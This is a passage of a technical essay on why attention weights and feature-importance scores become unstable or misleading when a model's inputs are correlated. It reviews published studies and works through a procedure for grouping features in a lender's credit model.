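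This is strong evidence against showing a doctor the attention map from a single training run as if it were a fact about the patient. Yadav and Subbian also take it as a challenge to faithfulness, but that follows less directly, because models that rely on different measurements should have different maps. They changed the starting parameters but not the correlation between measurements, so we can't tell from their result how much correlation contributed to the variation.

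Switching to another attribution method may not solve the problem. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) finds that gradient, occlusion and permutation methods also work poorly on clinical time series, where the relation between measurements and outcome changes over time. It recommends methods that learn which parts of the record to mask.

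*Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) is more relevant to the lender because it used tabular data, from a Korean health survey, to identify people with diabetes. All four of its attention models predicted very well, but their attention weights agreed poorly with the strength of each variable's own association with diabetes. The models that allowed for uncertainty in the attention weights produced more consistent ones, but these agreed no better with the associations.

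Correlation between variables could cause this mismatch even if nothing is wrong with the attention weights. A variable may be strongly associated with diabetes on its own and still receive little attention because other variables already provide the same information. But this is a guess, because Kim and colleagues did not vary the correlation.

### The ADHD gene study

*Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* (Ali, 2026) tested attention as a guide to ADHD-associated genes. The study used blood samples from 39 people with ADHD and 37 without, including 16 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had the diagnosis. Ali trained a graph attention network, in which each gene attends only to genes linked to it. Ali linked two genes if their activity had a correlation of at least 0.6, positive or negative,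 or if a database listed an interaction between their proteins.

Genes with more attention tended to have lower permutation importance and SHAP values. Across all 475 genes, attention had a rank correlation of −0.35 with permutation importance and −0.22 with SHAP. Among the top 100 genes, the correlations were −0.57 and −0.41. The correlations across all 475 genes are more reliable, because selecting genes for a high rank can create a negative correlation. For example, if we pooled the top 100 genes from two unrelated rankings of 475, the expected correlation within that pool would be about −0.58.

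The way Ali scored attention may also have contributed. One of Ali's scores averaged the attention over all of a gene's links. In a standard graph attention network, the weights a gene gives its $k$ neighbours sum to one, so they average exactly $1/k$ whatever the network has learned. A gene correlated with many others would then tend to score low just because it has many links.

Ali suggests instead that attention tracked something technical, such as the total amount of RNA in a sample, because several heavily attended genes were correlated with markers of many unrelated types of blood cell. This explanation is plausible, but Ali identified those genes by a different score, based on how attention differed between people with and without ADHD, so they may not be the genes responsible for the negative correlations.

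A larger problem is that the network may not have learned anything about ADHD. Its AUC of 0.644 was not significantly higher than the average of 0.613 for networks trained on shuffled diagnoses (p = 0.327). SHAP and permutation importance were also only weakly correlated (0.27). The study therefore gives good reason not to treat heavily attended genes as discoveries, but it isn't an example of an accurate model with a misleading attention map. It also can't isolate the effect of correlation, because Ali kept the correlation threshold fixed.

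### Causes other than redundancy

Leemann and colleagues came closest to varying redundancy, by changing how often a word was repeated. The other experiments probably used correlated inputs but didn't vary how correlated they were. Some of the comparisons still help separate redundancy from other causes.

The best evidence concerns mixing, in which a token takes on information from other tokens before it reaches the attention layer. Jain and Wallace tested LSTM and averaging models on the same film reviews, and the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 for the LSTM and about 0.65 for the averaging model. Redundancy among the words can't explain that difference by itself, because it was the same for both models. When Serrano and Smith removed the part of the network that mixes words, attention rankings did about as well as gradient rankings or better.

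Mixing can also create redundancy that the original text didn't have. If a recurrent network spreads the content of one decisive word over many positions, the attention layer receives many partial copies of it. Serrano and Smith found evidence of this when their recurrent models kept their predictions after far more erasures than models in which each word could mix only with its two neighbours on either side. A transformer mixes tokens in every layer, so weights in its later layers may have the same problem even when the original columns are independent.

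Value vectors of different sizes are another cause, since a token with a large weight and a tiny value vector adds little to the output. The network can also discard or amplify information after attention. Kim and colleagues give the example of a heavily attended variable that has almost no influence because the next layer multiplies it by weights close to zero. To avoid this, they designed their models to pass the attention-weighted inputs to the output without another layer of learned weights.

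An experiment could separate these causes by training an averaging model and a transformer on tables generated with different, chosen levels of correlation between columns. If attention became less faithful in the averaging model as correlation rose, mixing could not be the cause.

### When attention has found the right inputs

In tests where researchers knew which inputs mattered, attention has often identified them. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) tested models that classify whole sets of items, using data where the signal in each item was known. Attention was usually informative about which items mattered. But some models classified well while attending to the wrong items, so their performance didn't reveal the problem. Averaging attention over several models made such failures less common in some settings but not in others, possibly because the models disagreed too much.

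The tests where attention succeeded suggest when it is more likely to work as an explanation. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention agreed best with gradients when the model had not mixed information between words beforehand, and it was hardest to manipulate when a few words decided the answer. In TabPFN-Wide's recovery test, all the competing columns were random, so none could substitute for an informative one. Attention is also more likely to explain a prediction when the model needs it, which an analyst can check by replacing the learned weights with equal ones, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did.

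Agreement with established science is weaker evidence that attention explains a prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes a model that estimates the depth of anaesthesia from brain waves. The model gave more weight to slow waves when it predicted deeper anaesthesia, which fits what physiologists already know. But frequencies in the same recording may rise and fall together, and a model could rely mainly on one while spreading its attention over the others.

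## How to explain a model whose inputs are correlated

The lender's analyst can't rely on how attention divides between income and deposits, but may not need to. The analyst could instead explain the two columns as a group, average the explanations of many models, or train a model whose explanation is more stable. Each option computes something different from a ranking of single columns, and each has a drawback.

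### Adding up a group's attention, or taking the group away

The simplest score for a group is the sum of its members' attention weights. When the members have the same content, that sum determines what the group adds to a head's output. But it is a poor measure of importance because it grows with the number of copies. In the worked example, A and B each started with 43.5% of the attention. After eight copies of A were added to the table, A's group had 87.4% and B had 9.7%, although the copies added no new information about A.

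Averaging over the group fixes this example, since each A token has 9.7%, the same as B. But the average fails if the network has lowered the copies' logits to compensate for how many there are.

| How the network responds to the copies | Sum over A's group | Average over A's group | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 87.4% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Logits lowered to offset the copies exactly | 43.5% | 4.8% | 43.5% |

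The average treats A and B equally in the top row, and the sum does in the bottom row. An analyst can't tell from a single attention map which row applies.

Removing the whole group avoids this problem. If the label depends on $x_A + x_B$ as before, a model refitted without A and all its copies has a ROC-AUC of 0.83, and so does a model refitted without B. The number of copies makes no difference. TabPFN doesn't need refitting, only another pass without those columns.

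Shuffling the group is an alternative that keeps the model and its columns fixed. The analyst has to shuffle the columns together, so that each borrower receives another borrower's income along with that same borrower's deposits. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_j$, the expected squared error then rises by

$$2\,\text{Var}\Big(\sum_{j \in G} \beta_j x_j\Big)$$

Shuffling two exact copies together gives a score of 2 whether their coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3 or any other pair that sums to 1. Shuffling them separately gave scores of 0.98 and 0.18, which total only 1.16. Joint shuffling can still create impossible rows if the group correlates with columns outside it, for example by pairing a tiny income with a huge loan.

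Adding up Shapley values is safer than adding up attention, but it can also fail when features interact. In the earlier example, where only the two coins together determine the label, observational Shapley importance gives each coin half the credit. Adding a copy of the first coin to the table raises the second coin's share to two thirds. The first coin and its copy get a sixth each, so together they get a third, less than the half the first coin had alone.

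Merging the copies into one feature before the calculation restores the equal shares. Merging columns that seem redundant and recomputing the scores can therefore help check any explanation. If the group's total changes, the explanation depends partly on how the table happens to divide its information into columns.

### Where one group ends

Groups of correlated features can keep a stable ranking across retraining even when the individual features don't. Caraker and colleagues simulated tables with four groups of five features and a correlation of 0.9 within each group. After retraining, features from the same group swapped places in 48% of comparisons, and features from different groups in fewer than 2%. However, the researchers had built these groups into the data.

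For real tables, they recommend grouping features whose correlation is above 0.5 in absolute value, though they lowered the threshold to 0.3 for a German credit dataset. In the Lending Club data, the three correlated pairs had correlations of 0.86, 0.58 and 0.50, so a threshold of 0.6 would have grouped only the first pair.

The correlation threshold used to group features can greatly affect how important they look. Suppose a table records each borrower's mortgage debt, card debt and total debt, and the first two are independent with equal variance. Total debt then has a correlation of 0.71 with each of the others. If the grouping rule also joins columns linked through a third, a threshold of 0.7 puts all three in one group. Removing that group removes all the model's information about debt, so debt looks very important. With a threshold of 0.75 there are no groups, and debt looks irrelevant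 because removing any one column loses no information that the other two don't provide.

Correlation also misses columns related by a curve, and it would group income and spending from the household example, although neither can replace the other. Training a model to predict each column from the others catches curved relations and the debt example. It would still group income and spending, because they predict each other well, so the analyst also has to check how much worse the original model performs when a single member of a group is deleted. Reporting results at two or three grouping thresholds would show readers how much the results depend on the threshold.

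### Suppressing similar tokens together

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) does a kind of group removal inside a transformer. It multiplies one input token's attention logits by 0.1 in every head and layer, then measures how much the loss on the model's answer rises. With the text "Ben likes to eat burgers and", suppressing "burgers" lowered the probability of "fries" more than suppressing any other token.

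Suppressing one token at a time often fails when several carry the same information. A panda in a photograph covers many image patches, so the model can still recognise it when one patch is suppressed. AtMan therefore also suppresses every token whose starting vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the chosen token's (1 means that the vectors point in the same direction). It multiplies the logits of a token with similarity $s$ by $1 - 0.9s$, so more similar tokens are suppressed more strongly.

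In the worked example, multiplying one of the nine A logits by 0.1 lowers the group's share of attention from 87.4% to 86.1%, but multiplying all nine by 0.1 lowers it to 31.8%.

Multiplying logits to suppress a token can instead increase the attention it receives, because a negative logit moves up towards zero. A logit of zero doesn't change. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried adding a negative number to the logits, which always lowers them. This slightly improved the results without grouping and slightly worsened the results with grouping.

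In the main version, grouping clearly improved the results on OpenImages, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. AtMan's average precision was 65.5%, against 60.5% for the best competing method. On questions about short texts, its precision was 73.7% against 72.7%, but the competing method had slightly higher overall recall.

The image scores are less impressive than they look because the outlined objects covered 56% of the picture on average. By the paper's formulas, a map that scored every patch equally would reach about 56% precision and 100% recall. Suppressing similar patches together also tends to highlight the whole object, even if the model recognised the panda by its ears. The benchmark therefore supports grouping as a way to locate objects, but it is weaker evidence that grouping shows what the model uses.

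AtMan's similarity test would not find correlated columns in TabPFN. In Ye and colleagues' formula for TabPFN's starting tokens, the angle between two tokens in a row depends only on their random column vectors and on whether the two values have the same sign. So the tokens for income and deposits would be no more alike than those for income and branch code. An analyst would need to group columns by their correlations across rows, and could then suppress each group's tokens together.

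### Grouped selection weights in forecasting models

Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, built a forecasting model with a separate set of weights for reading off importance. At each time step, a small network takes all the variables as input and computes one logit for each. Softmax turns the logits into selection weights $v_j$, and the model passes on

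$$\sum_j v_j\, \tilde{\xi}_j$$

where $\tilde{\xi}_j$ is a processed vector for variable $j$. To rank the variables, Lim and colleagues collect these weights over the whole test set and report their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

The model benefits from the weights. When Lim and colleagues replaced them with coefficients that stay the same from case to case, a measure of forecast loss rose by more than 4% on average. But the weights, like attention weights, add up to a fixed total, so two copies of a variable can divide their share in many ways. Each variable also has its own processing network, so training can favour one copy.

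Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *OmniTFT*, adapted this model to predict vital signs and laboratory results in intensive care. They were concerned that many collinear measurements would spread the selection weights too thinly, so they added a penalty that acts on groups of variables. Their groups don't follow correlation, however. Each variable belongs to one of three fixed types of input, called unknown, known and observed. If $p_g$ is the share of selection weight on type $g$, the penalty at each time step is the entropy

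$$-\sum_g p_g \log p_g$$

which is lowest when one type has all the weight. Moving weight between two blood tests of the same type leaves every $p_g$ unchanged, so the penalty can't directly affect how collinear tests divide their share. Half of it also has no effect at all. For the future part of a forecast, only known inputs are available, so their share is always 1 and the entropy is always 0.

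OmniTFT's average error for heart rate was 4.1, compared with 13.5 for the original Temporal Fusion Transformer. The two models differ in four ways, including how data is sampled during training, so this comparison can't show how much the grouping contributed. Groups based on correlation would suit the stated purpose better. But the group totals could again grow with the number of copies, which would mislead an analyst who read them as importance.

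### Averaging over retrained models

DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP, addresses the way rankings depend on a single training run. Its core is simple: train $M$ models independently and average their SHAP importances. In the earlier formula for the flip rate, averaging divides $\sigma$, the spread between models, by $\sqrt{M}$, which gives

$$\Phi(-\sqrt{M}\,\Delta/\sigma)$$

The full method in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* trains 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree can use only 10% to 50% of the columns, which pushes different models towards different members of a correlated group. The method then drops the models that predict poorly and averages up to 30 of the rest, chosen to differ in which features they use.

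On the breast-cancer data, this raised the stability of the ranking from 0.376 for the best single model to 0.925, where 1 means identical rankings. Averaging models that differed only in their random seed reached about 0.862, so most of the gain came from averaging. In simulated linear data with a correlation of 0.9, both kinds of averaging reached about 0.98, only slightly above the 0.958 of a single tuned model.

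The hardest breast-cancer pair, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", is a more demanding test of the formula. The table compares the flip rates that Caraker and colleagues observed with those calculated from the formula using their estimate that $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15.

| Models averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed flip rate | 44.8% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |
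| Flip rate from the formula | 44% | 42% | 37% | 32% | 23% | 14% |

The flip rate of zero for ensembles of 50 is probably an artefact. Caraker and colleagues drew all these ensembles from the same 50 trained models. Unless they let a model count more than once, only one ensemble of 50 is possible, so there is no second one to compare it with. They calculate that this pair needs about 120 models to bring the flip rate down to 5%. Ensembles of 25 from the same pool would also share many models, so the rate for fully independent ensembles could be higher than 29.8%.

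For many other pairs, 25 models are enough. With 25 models, correlated pairs in a Taiwanese dataset of credit-card defaults had an average flip rate of 4%, although the rate was still 16% for the bill amounts of two neighbouring months.

Averaging over enough models will give even nearly equal features a stable order. The pair that was hardest to rank had average SHAP importances of 0.940 and 0.901. Even if that order held with more models, few decisions should depend on a difference of 4%.

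DASH gives up faithfulness to a particular model. In the simulated loan refusals, Caraker and colleagues report that averaging gave every refused applicant a stable main reason. But that reason can differ from the one SHAP gives for the model that refused the applicant.

Averaging can't remove an error that every run shares. If a network's attention to a group of correlated features grows with the number of copies in the group, averaging a hundred attention maps will reduce the random variation but leave that error in place.

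### Training for a more stable explanation

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, change the attention weights themselves. They start from a trained text classifier with attention weights $w$ and train substitute weights $\tilde{w}$ to minimise

$$D\big(y(\tilde{w}),\, y(w)\big) + \lambda_1 \max_{\|\delta\| \leq R} D\big(y(\tilde{w}),\, y(\tilde{w} + \delta)\big) + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{top-}k}(w, \tilde{w})$$

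Here $y$ is the prediction and $D$ measures how far apart two predictions are. The first term keeps the predictions close to the original ones, and the second keeps them steady when the substitute weights change slightly. The last term penalises differences between the two sets of weights on the most heavily weighted words.

The substitute weights were far more stable than the originals. Hu and colleagues added slight noise to a word's vector in a BERT classifier of film reviews. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention maps with and without noise was 0.005 for ordinary attention and below 0.000001 for SEAT. The F1 score dropped only from 0.912 to 0.907. In a small recurrent network, SEAT's maps also varied less between random seeds on three of the four datasets.

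Stability of this kind doesn't determine how attention should be divided among copies. When two words have identical vectors, the first two terms of the loss are the same however attention is divided between them. Only the last term depends on the division, and it is lowest when the division matches the original model's, even if that arose by chance. Equal weights on every word would also be perfectly stable, so a map can be stable without being faithful.

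Fröhlich and colleagues' local sample weighting reweights the training rows so that a feature no longer correlates with the others while the model estimates its effect. It has to give more weight to rows that break the usual pattern, such as borrowers with a high income and low deposits, and a table may contain few of these.

The cost is easy to calculate for two yes-or-no columns that are each "yes" half the time. To remove a correlation of $\rho$, the rows where the columns disagree must get as much total weight as the rows where they agree. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted rows that would give an average of the same precision, then falls from $n$ to

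$$n(1 - \rho^2)$$

Reweighting 10,000 rows leaves the equivalent of 1,900 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 400 at 0.98. If the features are exact copies, it leaves none, because they have the same value in every row. Reweighting therefore replaces a bias towards correlated features with more noise. It also trains a different model, so the result doesn't explain the one the lender already uses.

### A procedure for the credit table

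The lender's analyst should first decide whose question to answer. The rejected applicant wants to know about one decision by one model, so an average over other models can't fully explain it. The lender might want to know whether to keep paying for deposit data, in which case the analyst should measure removal importance.

The next step is to find the groups. Suppose the correlation is 0.98 between income and deposits, 0.4 between income and loan amount, and slightly less between deposits and loan amount, while branch code is unrelated to the rest. Income and deposits then form a group at any threshold between 0.4 and 0.98, so the exact threshold hardly matters here.

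Before trusting any importance score, the analyst can test it by adding an exact copy of a column, such as loan amount, and computing the scores again. If the model's predictions stay the same, the analyst knows in advance what result each measure should give.

| Measure | Loan amount after its copy joins the table | Loan amount and its copy as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature importance | Unchanged | Unchanged |
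| Removal importance | Zero | Unchanged |
| Observational Shapley importance | Half, if there are no interactions | Unchanged, if there are no interactions |

Attention weights have no correct value to compare with, but how they change when a feature is copied shows how the network handles copies. In the original worked example, if the network did not adjust, adding one copy of A would lower both A and B from 43.5% to 30.3% and raise the total for A and its copy to 60.6%. If the network compensated fully, A would fall to 21.8% and B would stay at 43.5%. Adding a random column instead would lower A and B only to 42.6%, so the analyst should run that as a control for the effect of widening the table.

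Because the copied loan-amount column is identical to the original, any gap between their attention weights cannot come from a difference in their data. If the gap between income and deposits is no larger, it gives the analyst no reason to rank one above the other. With TabPFN, it is worth redrawing the random column vectors several times to see how large such gaps get.

The analyst can now remove columns one at a time and in groups. The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical of nearly identical columns.

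| Columns removed | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.800 |
| Income | 0.798 |
| Deposits | 0.799 |
| Income and deposits | 0.720 |
| Loan amount | 0.760 |
| Branch code | 0.800 |

Income and deposits seem almost irrelevant when the analyst removes only one of them, but removing both shows that together they matter more than loan amount. The lender could stop buying deposit data with almost no loss of accuracy if it keeps the income column. To explain the applicant's predicted risk, the analyst would replace her income and deposits with pairs of values, each pair taken from a single other borrower, and record how the prediction changes.

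All of this should be repeated on different samples of past loans and, for a model that needs training, with different seeds. If there are enough loans, separate batches are better than overlapping samples from one small pool, because shared rows make the results agree more than they should.

Caraker and colleagues offer a quick screen that avoids the repeats and needs only one boosted-tree model. It compares how often the trees split on each feature. On the breast-cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable, but it missed almost three quarters of the unstable pairs. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is stable.

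The analyst also needs a rule for when to call two features tied. Caraker and colleagues compute

$$Z = \frac{|\text{mean difference}|}{\text{standard deviation}/\sqrt{M}}$$

over $M$ runs and treat a pair as unstable if $Z$ is below 1.96. This tests whether the average difference is zero, which isn't the same as whether the next run will agree. By their own formula, a pair that just passes with five runs would still flip in 19% of single runs, and one that just passes with 25 runs would flip in 35%. For an explanation of a single model, it is better to leave out $\sqrt{M}$ and require the mean difference to be about twice the standard deviation across runs. Of 1,325 correlated pairs in six datasets, 228 had a ratio above 1.96, and every one of them had a flip rate below 5%.

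If income and deposits fail this test, the report should list them as tied and give the importance of the group. Caraker and colleagues suggest calling such features "interchangeable contributors". The term fits here because the removal table shows that either column can be removed without much loss. A tie in importance alone wouldn't justify it, since income and spending in the household example could tie and the model would still need both.

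The lender can then tell the applicant how much her recorded earnings, which the model receives as both income and deposits, raised her predicted risk. If she still wants to know which of the two mattered more, the analyst can change one and hold the other fixed. The answer would be true of the model used to refuse her, but it would rest on a combination of income and deposits that real borrowers rarely have, and next month's model might give the opposite answer.
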